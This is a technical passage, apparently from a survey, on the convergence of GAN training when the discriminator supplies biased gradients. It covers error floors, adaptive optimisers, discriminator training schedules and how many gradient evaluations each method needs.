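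which matches the upper bound that follows from the biased-descent theorem. Their result covers zero-respecting methods, which move a coordinate only after some earlier gradient estimate was non-zero in it.

The hard function is a chain of coordinates in which each one affects the gradient only after the previous one has moved. The gradient estimate usually omits the next coordinate and scales it up on the rare occasions when it appears, so the estimate is correct on average but the method has to wait for each coordinate. With F = 1, L = 10, sigma^2 = 1 and zeta = 0.1, the second part of the expression is at most 10^5. The theorem's bound falls to twice the floor after 8 x 10^5 steps, and further training can at most halve it.

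Second and higher derivatives do not remove the floor either. Shyam and Bullins study methods that also receive biased estimates of these derivatives, and still target a gradient norm of order eps + B, where B is the largest bias of any derivative. Without bias, second derivatives reduce the number of queries from order 1/eps^4 to order 1/eps^3, and third and higher derivatives do not reduce it further. With bias, second derivatives remain the best choice for methods that average over batches, but a variance-reduction scheme, which reuses earlier estimates to cut the noise, gains from higher derivatives when the bias is of constant size.

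### Bias proportional to the gradient

When zeta is zero, the floor disappears for every m below 1. The length of the bias is then at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the length of the true gradient. The angle between the received and true gradients therefore stays below 90 degrees, and the bias cannot cancel the true gradient except where grad Phi is zero. At m = 1, the bias could equal -grad Phi, and the generator would not move.

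A proportional error only slows convergence, as with the toy critic that always reached 90 per cent of phi*. In the general theorem, it increases the number of steps by a factor of 1/(1 - m) without noise and by 1/(1 - m)^2 when noise dominates.

In distributed training, top-k compression reduces communication by sending only the k largest of the gradient's d coordinates, which gives m = 1 - k/d and zeta = 0. In the 2020 experiments, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 using 1% of the gradient coordinates reached the same training error as ordinary SGD, but later in training. These runs used momentum, which the theorem does not cover.

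The bounds based on the discriminator gap give m = 0 and a zeta squared proportional to eps_D, so a discriminator with a fixed gap leaves an error floor. For the bias to be proportional to the gradient, the gap has to shrink at least as fast as ||grad Phi||^2, which means the discriminator must become more accurate as the generator converges.

Much of the wider theory distinguishes between absolute and relative error. Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, review methods that use inexact function values and gradients, and include nested optimisation among the sources of inexactness. They describe an inexact gradient by its absolute error, its relative error, and the absolute and relative parts of its variance, which correspond to zeta, sqrt(m), sigma and sqrt(M) in the notation used here. They conclude that small enough relative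 errors are often fairly harmless, while absolute errors generally limit the accuracy a method can guarantee.

The review also covers line searches, which choose each step size by comparing function values. In a GAN, the current adversarial loss differs from Phi by exactly eps_D, so a line search that uses this loss cannot reliably detect a decrease in Phi smaller than eps_D.

### Small gradients on a run that diverges

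The theorem bounds the gradient norm, but the generator's objective can get worse while that bound holds. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* shows this with the Huber loss, equal to |x| outside the interval from -1 to 1 and to x^2/2 + 1/2 inside it. Suppose that descent uses the true slope minus 2. From any starting point above 1, the true slope is 1 and the slope used is -1, so x and the loss both grow by gamma at every step. The bias bound holds with m = 0 and zeta^2 = 4, so the theorem bounds the average squared slope by roughly 4. The squared slope of this function never exceeds 1, so that bound is satisfied even as the loss increases.

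The reversed critic makes the one-point Wasserstein GAN diverge in the same way.

A smaller bias can also cause divergence if the gradient fades far from the solution, as it does for the Jensen-Shannon objective when the generated samples are far from the data. Suppose Phi(theta) = theta^2/(1 + theta^2), with slope 2 theta/(1 + theta^2)^2, and the gradient estimate has a constant bias of -0.1. A generator that starts at theta = 1 has a true slope of 0.5 and receives 0.4, so it moves left and settles near 0.05. One that starts at theta = 3 has a true slope of 0.06 and receives -0.04, so it moves right forever while Phi climbs towards 1. Both runs are consistent with the theorem, since the true slope ends up no larger than 0.1 in either.

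Bias from a small discriminator gap can be less harmful than arbitrary bias of the same size. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* points out that the inexact oracle of Devolder and colleagues is a stronger condition than the bias bound, because on the Huber loss the oracle's error has to vanish as the point y where it is evaluated grows. For y above 1, the oracle gives a line that passes at most delta below the function at y and never rises above the function. Comparing the two at x = 1 shows that the line's slope is at least 1 - delta/(y - 1), so for large y it is almost exactly 1, the true gradient.

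If the adversarial loss is convex in theta for every discriminator, a small gap prevents the escape. This conclusion does not apply to the reversed Wasserstein critic, because its bend makes the loss concave in theta just before the generated point.

The PL condition rules out the whole problem. Suppose that ||grad Phi||^2 is at least 2 nu (Phi - min Phi) for some nu > 0. Inserting this into the modified descent lemma shows that each step multiplies the expected excess Phi - min Phi by at most 1 - gamma nu (1 - m) and then adds at most gamma zeta^2/2 + gamma^2 L sigma^2/2. Over T steps the additions form a geometric series, and the result is

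E Phi(theta_T) - min Phi <= (1 - gamma nu (1 - m))^T F + (zeta^2 + gamma L sigma^2)/(2 nu (1 - m)).

This guarantee is stronger because it bounds the value of Phi, it applies to the last iterate, and the initial excess shrinks exponentially. With L = 10, nu = 1, m = 0, no noise and gamma = 0.1, the first term falls from 1 to 0.001 in 66 steps.

The floor remains, now as an excess of zeta^2/(2 nu (1 - m)) over the minimum. In the toy GAN, nu is 1/mu, so a critic with constant error e gives a floor of mu e^2/2. The generator stops at exactly this excess, which equals the critic's gap below its maximum.

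All these guarantees concern averages over many possible runs. In *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations*, Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026) prove results that hold with probability one for a bias that never fades. They let the step sizes shrink, so the iterates approximately follow a differential equation with a bounded disturbance. They assume this equation is input-to-state stable, which means that a bounded disturbance eventually displaces the system by a limited distance that goes to zero with the disturbance. Then, if the iterates stay bounded, they enter any chosen neighbourhood of the equilibrium and remain there, provided the bias is small enough.

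The Huber example violates the boundedness assumption. Paul and colleagues prove boundedness for updates whose average is Lipschitz in the parameters, given a suitable energy function that decreases far from the equilibrium. Their result covers stochastic gradient descent under the PL condition and other standard conditions. It requires every path to lead to the same equilibrium, which is not true of a GAN with many stationary points.

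### A weaker condition on the gradient

The bias bound is stricter than descent requires. A toy critic that always equals 3 phi* gives a gradient with the correct direction but three times the correct size. The bias is then 2 grad Phi, so the bound would need m = 4, which the theorem does not allow. Even so, a step size of mu/3 takes the generator straight to the data mean. Wasserstein critics can have this scaling error if training limits their slope to the wrong constant.

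Demidovich and colleagues replace the bias bound by two conditions that they call Biased ABC. The expected gradient must be aligned with the true one, up to an allowance c:

<grad Phi, E g> >= q ||grad Phi||^2 - c.

The expected squared size of the sampled gradient must also have a limit:

E ||g||^2 <= 2A (Phi - inf Phi) + B ||grad Phi||^2 + C.

The triple-strength critic has q = 3, B = 9 and all other constants zero. The alignment condition is needed because g = -grad Phi satisfies the second condition with B = 1, yet a small descent step using this g increases Phi. Demidovich and colleagues prove that Biased ABC is the weakest of the nine sets of assumptions they compare, including the one built on the bias bound. The constant A allows the gradient estimate to grow with the value of the objective, which happens when the estimate uses a subset of the data.

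Their Theorem 3 says that if gamma is at most q/(L B), then

min over t < T of E ||grad Phi(theta_t)||^2 <= 2 (1 + L A gamma^2)^T F/(q gamma T) + L C gamma/q + c/q.

The three terms again stand for time, noise and bias. The first contains a factor that can grow exponentially with T, but a step size of at most 1/sqrt(L A T) keeps it below e, so the theorem still gives convergence.

Every gradient that satisfies the bias bound also satisfies Biased ABC, with A = 0, B = 2 (M + 1)(1 + m), C = 2 (M + 1) zeta^2 + sigma^2, q = (1 - m)/2 and c = zeta^2/2. The floor c/q is still zeta^2/(1 - m), but the other two terms at least double and the largest permitted step is at least four times smaller. In the example with F = 1, L = 10, sigma^2 = 1 and zeta^2 = 0.01, the bound rises from 0.038 to 0.067 at T = 10^5 and from 0.013 to 0.016 at T = 10^7. Demidovich and colleagues call the translated constants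 too pessimistic and recommend computing the constants directly for each estimator.

The simpler theorem is therefore the better choice for a GAN whose bias bound has m well below 1. Biased ABC is worth its added complexity when the generator's gradient has roughly the right direction but the wrong scale.

### When Phi has kinks

If Phi is only weakly convex, the theorem of Jin and colleagues for an approximate max-oracle takes the place of the biased-descent theorem. Here the max-oracle is a discriminator whose gap never exceeds eps_D. Let f be l-smooth, let G be the largest norm of the generator's gradient, and let Phi_s be the Moreau envelope with s = 1/(2l). With T + 1 steps of size gamma = gamma_0/sqrt(T + 1), where gamma_0 is any positive constant, Theorem 31 of Jin and colleagues states that a randomly chosen iterate satisfies

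E ||grad Phi_s||^2 <= 2 (Phi_s(theta_0) - min Phi + l G^2 gamma_0^2)/(gamma_0 sqrt(T + 1)) + 4 l eps_D.

The proof follows the envelope instead of Phi. Let theta' be the point that attains the minimum in the definition of Phi_s(theta_t). Since theta' is also a candidate in the minimum that defines Phi_s(theta_{t+1}),

Phi_s(theta_{t+1}) <= Phi(theta') + l ||theta_{t+1} - theta'||^2.

Expanding the square around theta_t gives

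Phi_s(theta_{t+1}) <= Phi_s(theta_t) + 2 gamma l <g, theta' - theta_t> + gamma^2 l G^2.

By the approximate-subgradient inequality, the inner product is at most Phi(theta') - Phi(theta_t) + eps_D + (l/2) ||theta' - theta_t||^2. The discriminator's error enters only through this bound.

It remains to measure the progress. The function that theta' minimises, Phi(x) + l ||x - theta_t||^2, is l-strongly convex, so its value at theta_t exceeds its minimum by at least (l/2) ||theta' - theta_t||^2. Since grad Phi_s(theta_t) = 2l (theta_t - theta'), the inequalities combine into

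(gamma/2) ||grad Phi_s(theta_t)||^2 <= Phi_s(theta_t) - Phi_s(theta_{t+1}) + 2 gamma l eps_D + gamma^2 l G^2.

Adding these up over the run and dividing gives the theorem.

The bound has the same structure as for smooth Phi, except that its step-size term contains G^2, the squared size of the gradient, where the smooth theorem has only the noise variance. This term persists even without noise, which explains the slower rate. With l = 2, G = 3, an initial excess of 1 and eps_D = 0.01, bringing the first part of the bound down to the floor of 0.08 takes about 45,000 steps with the best gamma_0.

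For smooth Phi, the smoothness bound on the bias gives a floor of 2 (L + l') eps_D. If L and l' both equal l, this is 4 l eps_D, the same as the floor in the max-oracle theorem. The result is also stronger, because it bounds the gradient of Phi itself, while the max-oracle theorem bounds only the gradient of the envelope.

### Adaptive optimisers

Most GANs use Adam, which differs from plain gradient descent in two ways. It follows a running average of recent gradients (momentum), and it divides each coordinate of the update by the square root of a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient.

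Rescaling the coordinates can make a step raise Phi even when the bias bound holds. Suppose grad Phi has one coordinate equal to 1 and twenty equal to 0.1, and the bias subtracts 0.2 from each of the twenty. The squared bias is 0.8 and the squared gradient is 1.2, so m is 2/3, and a small plain gradient step lowers Phi. The received gradient is 1 in the first coordinate and -0.1 in the others. If the optimiser rescales every coordinate to size 1, keeping its sign, the update's inner product with grad Phi is 1 - 20 x 0.1 = -1, so a small descent step raises Phi.

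Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, prove what they describe as the first convergence results for adaptive steps with biased gradients. They cover Adagrad, which divides by the root of the average over all past squared gradients, and RMSProp, which uses a running average that forgets old gradients. They assume that Phi is L-smooth, that every sampled gradient has norm at most G, and that the step size decreases like 1/sqrt(t). After T steps the expected squared gradient at a random iterate is then of order

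log T/sqrt(T) + (a bias term).

If the norm of the bias falls at least as fast as t^(-1/4), the rate is the same as without bias. If the bias is constant, the error bound again does not shrink to zero.

The floor may be much higher than for plain descent. Under the assumptions of Surendran and colleagues, the scaling factors lie between (G^2 + delta)^(-1/2) and delta^(-1/2), where delta is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without noise, a direct calculation from these two bounds alone multiplies the floor zeta^2 by (G^2 + delta)/delta. For G = 1 and delta = 10^-8, the multiplier is about 10^8, which makes the guarantee useless unless the bias is tiny. Real runs need not come near this worst case, but no general theorem rules it out.

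Noise can also give the average update the wrong sign when the scaling and the gradient come from the same batch. Suppose a coordinate of the gradient is 10 with probability 0.1 and -1 otherwise. Its average is 0.1, but if the optimiser divides each sample by its own size, the average update is 0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8. The general theorems of Surendran and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the scaled update is aligned with the true gradient on average. Their statement for Adagrad and RMSProp replaces this assumption with the limits on the gradient and its bias. That is safe if the optimiser computes the scaling from earlier batches only, and nearly safe for Adagrad, where the weight of each new batch shrinks towards zero. RMSProp gives the newest batch a fixed weight, so a reader should check the alignment separately.

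Their closest result to Adam is for AMSGRAD, a variant that includes momentum and in which the running average of squared gradients never decreases in any coordinate. The scaling factors therefore never increase, and the proof depends on this. Adam's factors can rise again after a period of small gradients, so the theorem does not extend to Adam, which an earlier version of the paper lists as future work.

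The gap is narrower for GANs because practitioners often turn off Adam's momentum, and Adam without momentum is RMSProp apart from a correction in the early steps. Arjovsky and colleagues used RMSProp for the original Wasserstein GAN. The assumption of bounded gradients is harder to meet, particularly with the non-saturating loss, whose gradients can become very large when the discriminator is confident. Clipping the gradients enforces the assumption but adds more bias.

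The experiments in the 2024 version indicate how accurate the gradient needs to be in practice. Surendran and colleagues trained importance-weighted autoencoders, generative models whose gradient bias is inversely proportional to the number of samples per estimate. They increased the number of samples with the step t like t^alpha, so the bias fell like t^(-alpha). Larger values of alpha gave faster convergence per step up to a threshold, and made little difference beyond it. On CIFAR-10 with Adagrad, alpha = 1/4 converged faster in seconds than alpha = 1/2, because the extra samples took more time than the smaller bias saved. In the theory, too, raising alpha above 1/4 does not improve the convergence guarantee.

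## Choosing how much to train the discriminator

The error floor must be below the target accuracy eps. This limits the bias, and the bias bounds then give the largest permitted gap eps_D. The number of discriminator steps needed to reach this gap depends mainly on the condition number kappa = l/mu, where l is the smoothness constant of f and mu is its strong concavity constant in phi. When kappa is large, the loss can be almost flat in some directions of phi, and gradient ascent makes slow progress along them.

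### Training from scratch at each generator step

The simplest form of nested training restarts the discriminator after every generator step and runs gradient ascent with step size 1/l. Write d for the distance from phi to phi*, and g for the gradient of f in phi. One ascent step changes the squared distance to

d^2 - (2/l) <g, phi* - phi> + ||g||^2/l^2.

Strong concavity makes the inner product at least the current gap plus (mu/2) d^2, and smoothness makes ||g||^2 at most 2l times the gap. The gap cancels, which leaves at most (1 - 1/kappa) d^2. The gap itself shrinks at the same rate. After K steps from a starting distance of at most D, it is at most

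(1 - 1/kappa)^K l D^2/2,

so reaching eps_D takes about

K = kappa log(l D^2/(2 eps_D))

steps. For the generator, Lin and colleagues prove that Phi is L-smooth with L at most 2 kappa l. Without noise, the biased-descent theorem then bounds the average squared gradient by 4 kappa l F/T + zeta^2, where F is the initial excess of Phi. Allowing each term half of eps^2 gives T = 8 kappa l F/eps^2 generator steps. The strong-concavity bound, zeta^2 = 2 l^2 eps_D/mu, gives eps_D = eps^2/(4 kappa l).

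With l = 1, F = 1 and D = 10, the budget is as follows:

| eps | kappa | Generator steps | Discriminator steps for each | Total discriminator steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 8,000 | 116 | 930,000 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 32,000 | 130 | 4.2 million |
| 0.1 | 20 | 16,000 | 252 | 4.0 million |

Halving eps quadruples the number of generator steps but adds only 14 discriminator steps per generator step, because the gap shrinks geometrically. Doubling kappa roughly doubles both the number of generator steps and the number of discriminator steps per generator step. The total is therefore of order kappa^2 eps^-2 times a logarithm, the rate that Lin and colleagues prove for this schedule.

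Noise in the discriminator's gradient increases the number of samples needed. With batches of M samples and variance sigma^2 per sample, each ascent step adds at most sigma^2/(l^2 M) to the expected squared distance from phi*. Since each step also removes a fraction 1/kappa of that distance, it levels off at about kappa sigma^2/(l^2 M). The squared bias then levels off at about kappa sigma^2/M, and more steps do not lower it. Bringing it down to eps^2/2 takes M = 2 kappa sigma^2/eps^2 samples per step, or 2,000 for kappa = 10, sigma^2 = 1 and eps = 0.1. Multiplying the number of generator steps, discriminator steps per generator step and samples per discriminator step gives a total of order kappa^3 eps^-4 sampled gradients, again times a logarithm.

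The formula for K requires D, l and mu, which are rarely known. The bound ||b|| <= kappa ||g|| gives a stopping rule that does not require D. The discriminator is trained until the norm of its gradient is at most eps/(1.42 kappa), which is 0.007 in the first row of the table. Sebbouh, Cuturi and Peyré (2021) observe in *Randomized Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent* that practitioners rarely train to a prescribed accuracy, and instead fix a number of ascent steps and keep the discriminator's weights from one generator step to the next.

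### Warm starts

Keeping the weights helps because the optimal discriminator moves only a limited distance. Suppose the generator moves from theta to theta'. The old optimum phi*(theta) had zero gradient under the old loss, so by smoothness its gradient under the new loss is at most l ||theta' - theta||. Strong concavity makes the gradient at least mu times the distance to the new optimum. Hence

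||phi*(theta') - phi*(theta)|| <= kappa ||theta' - theta||.

This inequality also removes the logarithm from the budget. Let e_t be the distance from phi to phi* when the generator takes step t, and let u_t be the true gradient there. The received gradient has norm at most ||u_t|| + l e_t. With a generator step size of 1/(2 kappa l), the optimum therefore moves by at most (||u_t|| + l e_t)/(2l). If the next round of ascent cuts the distance to a third, then

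l e_{t+1} <= (1/2) l e_t + (1/6) ||u_t||.

The bias is at most l e_t. At each generator step, this bound halves and then grows by a sixth of the true gradient's norm. Over a whole run, the total squared bias is therefore at most 2/9 of the total squared gradient norm, plus a constant that depends only on the first step. The biased-descent theorem only requires the bias bound to hold in total, so it applies with m = 2/9. The constant's contribution to the average vanishes as T grows, so there is no error floor, even though the discriminator is never trained to a prescribed gap.

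Cutting the distance to a third takes about 2.2 kappa ascent steps, regardless of eps. For kappa = 10 and eps = 0.1, that is 21 discriminator steps for each of about 5,150 generator steps, after one long initial round. The total is 108,000 discriminator steps, compared with 930,000 when every round starts from scratch.

Restarting the critic can create a floor, but restarting it from phi = 0 in the toy GAN does not. After K ascent steps of size alpha, a fraction q = (1 - alpha mu)^K of the distance to phi* remains, so the critic reaches (1 - q) phi*. The bias, -q phi*, is proportional to phi*, so m = q^2 and zeta = 0. For alpha mu = 0.5 and K = 3, q is 0.125 and m is 0.016, and the generator still converges to the data mean.

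If every round starts from phi = 1 instead, the critic ends at (1 - q) phi* + q. The generator stops when this value is zero, where the true gradient is phi* = -q/(1 - q), or about -0.14 for q = 0.125. Restarting from 0 avoids this floor only because 0 is the optimal critic for a perfect generator, which random initial weights generally are not. A warm-started critic avoids the floor whatever its initial value, because its starting point in each round approaches the optimum as the generator settles. In the toy GAN, warm starting converges for every generator step size below 2 mu (1 + q)/(1 - q), which is 2.57 mu for the same q.

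### One step each

Two-time-scale training is the extreme case of warm starting, with one discriminator step per generator step. Heusel and colleagues proposed it for GANs in 2017 as the two time-scale update rule. Each discriminator step removes only about 1/kappa of the squared distance to phi*, so the generator must move slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up.

The proof by Lin and colleagues follows the squared tracking error delta_t = ||phi_t - phi*(theta_t)||^2. The ascent step multiplies this error by 1 - 1/kappa, and then the optimum moves by at most kappa eta ||g||, where eta is the generator's step size and g now denotes its received gradient. Separating the old error from the movement costs half of the contraction and puts a factor of 2 kappa on the squared movement. Since ||g||^2 is at most 2 ||u||^2 + 2 l^2 delta, the result is

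delta_t <= (1 - 1/(2 kappa) + 4 kappa^3 l^2 eta^2) delta_{t-1} + 4 kappa^3 eta^2 ||u_{t-1}||^2.

With eta = 1/(16 (kappa + 1)^2 l), the factor in front of delta_{t-1} is at most 1 - 1/(4 kappa). Summing the geometric series and multiplying by l^2 shows that the total squared bias over the run is at most

(1/16) (total of ||u_t||^2) + 4 kappa l^2 D^2.

This again bounds the bias summed over all steps, now with m = 1/16. The biased-descent theorem therefore gives an eps-stationary point within O((kappa^2 l F + kappa l^2 D^2)/eps^2) steps.

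The discriminator takes about kappa steps to correct an error. In that time its optimum drifts by about kappa x kappa eta ||u||, which biases the generator's gradient by about kappa^2 l eta ||u||. For this bias to stay smaller than the true gradient, the generator's step size eta must be below about 1/(kappa^2 l). Since the discriminator's step size is 1/l, the ratio between the two step sizes is of order kappa^2.

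Nested and two-time-scale training thus both need on the order of kappa^2 eps^-2 discriminator gradients, but nested training needs fewer generator gradients by a factor of kappa.

When the toy GAN updates both parameters at once, with step sizes alpha for the critic and eta for the generator and alpha mu at most 1, the update is linear in the pair (theta - a, phi). Its matrix has determinant 1 - alpha mu + alpha eta, and the pair converges exactly when this determinant is below 1, which means eta < mu. For mu = 0.1 and alpha = 1, a generator step size of 0.05 shrinks the error by about 2.5 per cent per step, while 0.2 makes the pair spiral outwards by about 5 per cent per step. If mu = 0, the pair doesn't converge for any positive generator step size.

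The theorem's step size for mu = 0.1 would be about 0.00045, over 200 times smaller than the largest that works. The proof accounts for some of this gap. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) reports a 2022 local analysis in which a step-size ratio of order kappa, rather than kappa^2, is necessary and sufficient for convergence near a stationary point. The toy GAN is consistent with this, since alpha/eta must exceed 1/mu, which is roughly kappa when l is close to 1.

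Updating the toy critic first and then using the new phi to update the generator relaxes the convergence condition for mu = 0.1 and alpha = 1 from eta < 0.1 to eta < 3.8. The iterates now converge at the step size of 0.2, where they previously spiralled outwards. For mu = 0, alternating the updates stops the outward spiral, but the parameters circle the solution forever.

When gradients are noisy, a single discriminator step cannot average out the gradient error, so Lin and colleagues again use batches of order kappa sigma^2/eps^2. The total number of gradient evaluations is of order kappa^3 eps^-4, without the logarithm. Single-sample batches require smaller steps and raise the total to kappa^3 eps^-5. The 2025 version still lists the gap between these totals as open for plain two-time-scale training, although modified algorithms have closed it.

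### Schedules in between

Most GAN code takes a few discriminator steps per generator step. Sebbouh and colleagues analysed a randomised version of this schedule, in which each iteration updates the generator with probability p and the discriminator otherwise. The discriminator therefore takes 1/p - 1 steps on average between generator steps. Their proof shows that the excess of Phi plus a suitably weighted tracking error decreases on average, apart from noise.

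Without noise, the total number of updates is of order kappa^2 eps^-2 for every p from 1/kappa to 1/2, a range that runs from about kappa discriminator steps per generator step down to one. The generator's step size must scale as 1/(p kappa^2 l), so it rises from about 1/(kappa^2 l) with one discriminator step to about 1/(kappa l) with kappa steps. Training the discriminator longer without raising the generator's step size wastes the extra work. With large batches, the same range of p gives kappa^3 eps^-4 sampled gradients. With small batches, the number is kappa^3 eps^-5, and p can be as low as eps/kappa^2.

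Large batches are unnecessary if one discriminator is optimal for each data sample separately. In that case, the rate is kappa^2 eps^-4 for any batch size. A GAN rarely meets this condition. In the toy GAN, the optimal critic for a single real sample x is (theta - x)/mu, which differs from sample to sample.

In experiments from this period, the best ratio of ascent to descent steps depended on the task, and none of the experiments trained a GAN. Sebbouh and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarially perturbed images, where the maximising variable is the perturbation. The best probability of taking a descent step was p = 0.25, or three ascent steps per descent step on average. At p = 0.1, the classifier updated too rarely. When they matched two sets of single-cell measurements with a regularised transport loss, the best value was p = 0.95, or about 19 descent steps per ascent step.

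In 2020, Lin and colleagues compared one ascent step with 20 on robust image classification and found that one step gave better test accuracy for the same training time. The two methods also differed in their step sizes, because the 20-step baseline used equal step sizes for the two players, while the one-step method used a descent step size 20 times smaller.

### When the loss is concave but not strongly concave

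Without strong concavity, the optimal discriminator can jump. In the earlier example, where the data is at 1, the generator outputs theta^2 and the critic weight phi is between -1 and 1, the best weight switches from -1 to 1 as theta passes 1. The distance to phi* can therefore change by 2 after an arbitrarily small generator step. The value Phi still changes continuously, and if the generator's gradient never exceeds G, one step of size eta changes Phi by at most eta G^2.

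Lin and colleagues therefore track the gap instead of the distance. They divide the run into blocks of B steps and compare the discriminator with the one that was optimal at the start of the block. Over a block, gradient ascent on a fixed concave function would have an average gap of order l D^2/B, and the generator's movement adds a term of order eta G^2 B. Choosing B to balance the two terms gives an average gap of order G D sqrt(l eta).

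The theorem of Jin and colleagues for weakly convex objectives has a floor of 4 l eps_D in the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope, and its proof also works with an average gap. Bringing the floor below eps^2 requires eta of order eps^4/(l^3 G^2 D^2). The generator then needs on the order of eps^-6 steps, or eps^-8 with noise and batches of one sample. Halving eps multiplies the number of gradient evaluations by 64 without noise and by 256 with it, compared with 4 and 16 for a strongly concave discriminator.

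Without noise, nested training also needs on the order of eps^-6 discriminator steps in total. The discriminator's optimality gap after K ascent steps is at most of order l D^2/K, so each generator step needs about l^2 D^2/eps^2 ascent steps, and the generator takes on the order of eps^-4 steps.

The toy GAN with mu = 0 and phi confined to the range from -1 to 1 shows why the generator's step size has to shrink with eps. Its objective is |theta - a|. Under simultaneous updates, theta keeps swinging around a, up to about sqrt(eta/alpha) away, without converging or diverging. With alpha = 1, a step size of 0.01 gives swings of about 0.1, and only a smaller step size reduces them.

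Another option is to subtract a small penalty (mu/2) ||phi||^2 from the loss. If ||phi|| is at most D, this lowers Phi by at most mu D^2/2. We can treat this decrease as a discriminator gap and set mu = eps^2/(4 l D^2) to keep its contribution to the floor below eps^2/2. The modified loss is strongly concave with kappa = 4 l^2 D^2/eps^2. The nested complexity of kappa^2 eps^-2 is then eps^-6, as before, but an algorithm with a better dependence on kappa also gives a better rate for concave losses.

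ReLU activations often introduce kinks in f itself, which are a separate difficulty. Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that two-time-scale training still works for Lipschitz losses with kinks if the losses are weakly convex in theta and the step sizes vary suitably over time. Up to logarithms, the complexity is of order eps^-6 for strongly concave discriminators and eps^-8 for concave ones.

### Discriminators that meet only a PL condition

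The nested budget hardly changes if the loss satisfies a PL condition in phi in place of strong concavity:

||gradient of f in phi||^2 >= 2 mu (Phi - f).

A gradient ascent step of size 1/l raises f by at least ||gradient||^2/(2l), which is at least 1/kappa of the gap. Each step therefore multiplies the gap by at most 1 - 1/kappa, so kappa log(initial gap/eps_D) steps are enough to bring it down to eps_D. The argument doesn't use concavity, and the bias bound from strong concavity still applies.

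If a toy critic scores x as (phi_1 + phi_2) x and has the penalty (mu/2)(phi_1 + phi_2)^2, its loss satisfies PL with constant 2 mu but isn't strongly concave, because a line of weight pairs is optimal. All the optimal pairs give the generator the same gradient. Replacing phi by phi^3 in the original toy loss breaks the PL condition, because the gradient at phi = 0 is zero however large the optimality gap is, so gradient ascent started there never moves.

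*Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity* (2021) covers such discriminators when each network takes one step per iteration. Alternating updates need kappa^4 eps^-4 sampled gradients. A smoothed version, which adds a penalty that keeps theta near a slowly moving reference point, needs kappa^2 eps^-4. Both use batches of constant size. The smoothed method needs fewer sampled gradients than plain two-time-scale training with such batches, which needs kappa^3 eps^-5, even though the smoothed method assumes less about the discriminator.

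In *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, Doan (2021) studies the limit of very small steps, in which both networks move continuously, theta at speed alpha and phi at speed beta. Doan adds the discriminator gap, weighted by a multiple of alpha/beta, to a measure of the generator's progress and proves that the sum decreases. If f satisfies PL conditions in both theta and phi, the sum falls exponentially, at a rate proportional to 1/kappa^2, and the networks approach a global solution. If f satisfies a PL condition only in phi, the combined gradient of f reaches eps after a time of order eps^-2.

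Both results have conditions that exclude even the toy GAN. One result requires PL in theta, which the toy loss does not satisfy because it is linear in theta. The other requires PL only in phi, but it also requires f to have a lower bound over both variables, and the toy loss falls without limit as phi grows. The analysis by Lin and colleagues requires a lower bound only on Phi. A time of order eps^-2 does not give the number of steps, which depends on the step size a discrete algorithm would need.

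### Faster methods from 2025 and 2026

The rate kappa^2 eps^-2 is far from the best possible. The 2025 paper by Lin and colleagues cites a lower bound of order sqrt(kappa) eps^-2 for gradient-based methods on smooth, strongly concave problems, and nested algorithms had already matched this bound up to logarithmic factors. For kappa = 100, the factor involving kappa is 10 in the lower bound and 10,000 in the rate kappa^2 eps^-2.

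The saving has two sources. First, adding l ||theta - z||^2 to the loss, for a fixed reference point z, makes the generator's problem strongly convex. Moving z amounts to descending the Moreau envelope of Phi, which is smooth with constant l rather than 2 kappa l, so it takes on the order of l F/eps^2 moves. Second, momentum reduces the computation needed to solve the problem for each z from order kappa to order sqrt(kappa).

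Zhang, Xu and So (2026), in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*, obtain both savings without an inner loop. Each iteration takes a trial step, recomputes the gradient there and uses it for the actual step, a technique called extragradient. It also applies momentum to phi and moves z a little towards the new theta, using at most three gradient evaluations in total. The leading term in the number of gradient evaluations is of order sqrt(kappa) l F eps^-2 for strongly concave discriminators and l^2 D F eps^-3 for concave ones. The penalty argument gives the same exponent, since sqrt(kappa) eps^-2 becomes eps^-3 when kappa is of order eps^-2. They also prove matching lower bounds for zero-respecting methods, extended to allow projections onto the permitted parameters.

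*Single-Loop Stochastic Projected Damped Extragradient Methods for Nonconvex–(Strongly) Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same month, covers noisy gradients. Its method draws three fresh batches per iteration. It needs kappa eps^-4 sampled gradients for strongly concave discriminators, compared with kappa^3 eps^-4 for two-time-scale training, and eps^-6 for concave ones, compared with eps^-8. If the sampled gradients are also Lipschitz on average, reusing earlier estimates to reduce the noise lowers the number needed in the strongly concave case to kappa^1.5 eps^-3, but the number in the concave case stays at eps^-6.

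Both papers also give rates for game stationarity, which means that both players' gradients are small at the current pair (theta, phi), after allowing for any constraints. For concave discriminators without noise, this takes only eps^-2.5, but the generator does not necessarily reach an eps-stationary point of Phi sooner. Lin and colleagues show that guaranteeing such a point requires gradients of order eps/kappa at the pair even with strong concavity, and of order eps^2 for concave losses. Reaching game stationarity at accuracy eps^2 would take eps^-5, more than the eps^-3 of the direct guarantee. Rates are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same kind of stationarity.

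All these methods change the training algorithm, so their guarantees do not apply to ordinary GAN code. The concavity they assume is also no easier to establish for a neural discriminator. The table lists complexities without constants or logarithmic factors. Where it gives two, the second is for noisy gradients.

| Assumption on the discriminator's problem | Schedule | Cost in gradients | What the theorem guarantees |
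|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Restart each time, about kappa log(1/eps_D) discriminator steps per generator step | kappa^2 eps^-2; kappa^3 eps^-4 | An eps-stationary point of Phi somewhere in the run |
| Strongly concave | Warm start, from 1 to about kappa discriminator steps, with a matching generator step size | kappa^2 eps^-2; kappa^3 eps^-4 with large batches | The same |
| Strongly concave | Extragradient with momentum and a moving reference point | sqrt(kappa) eps^-2; kappa eps^-4 | A small gradient of the Moreau envelope of Phi, on average |
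| PL | Alternating single steps with a moving reference point | kappa eps^-2; kappa^2 eps^-4 | An eps-stationary point |
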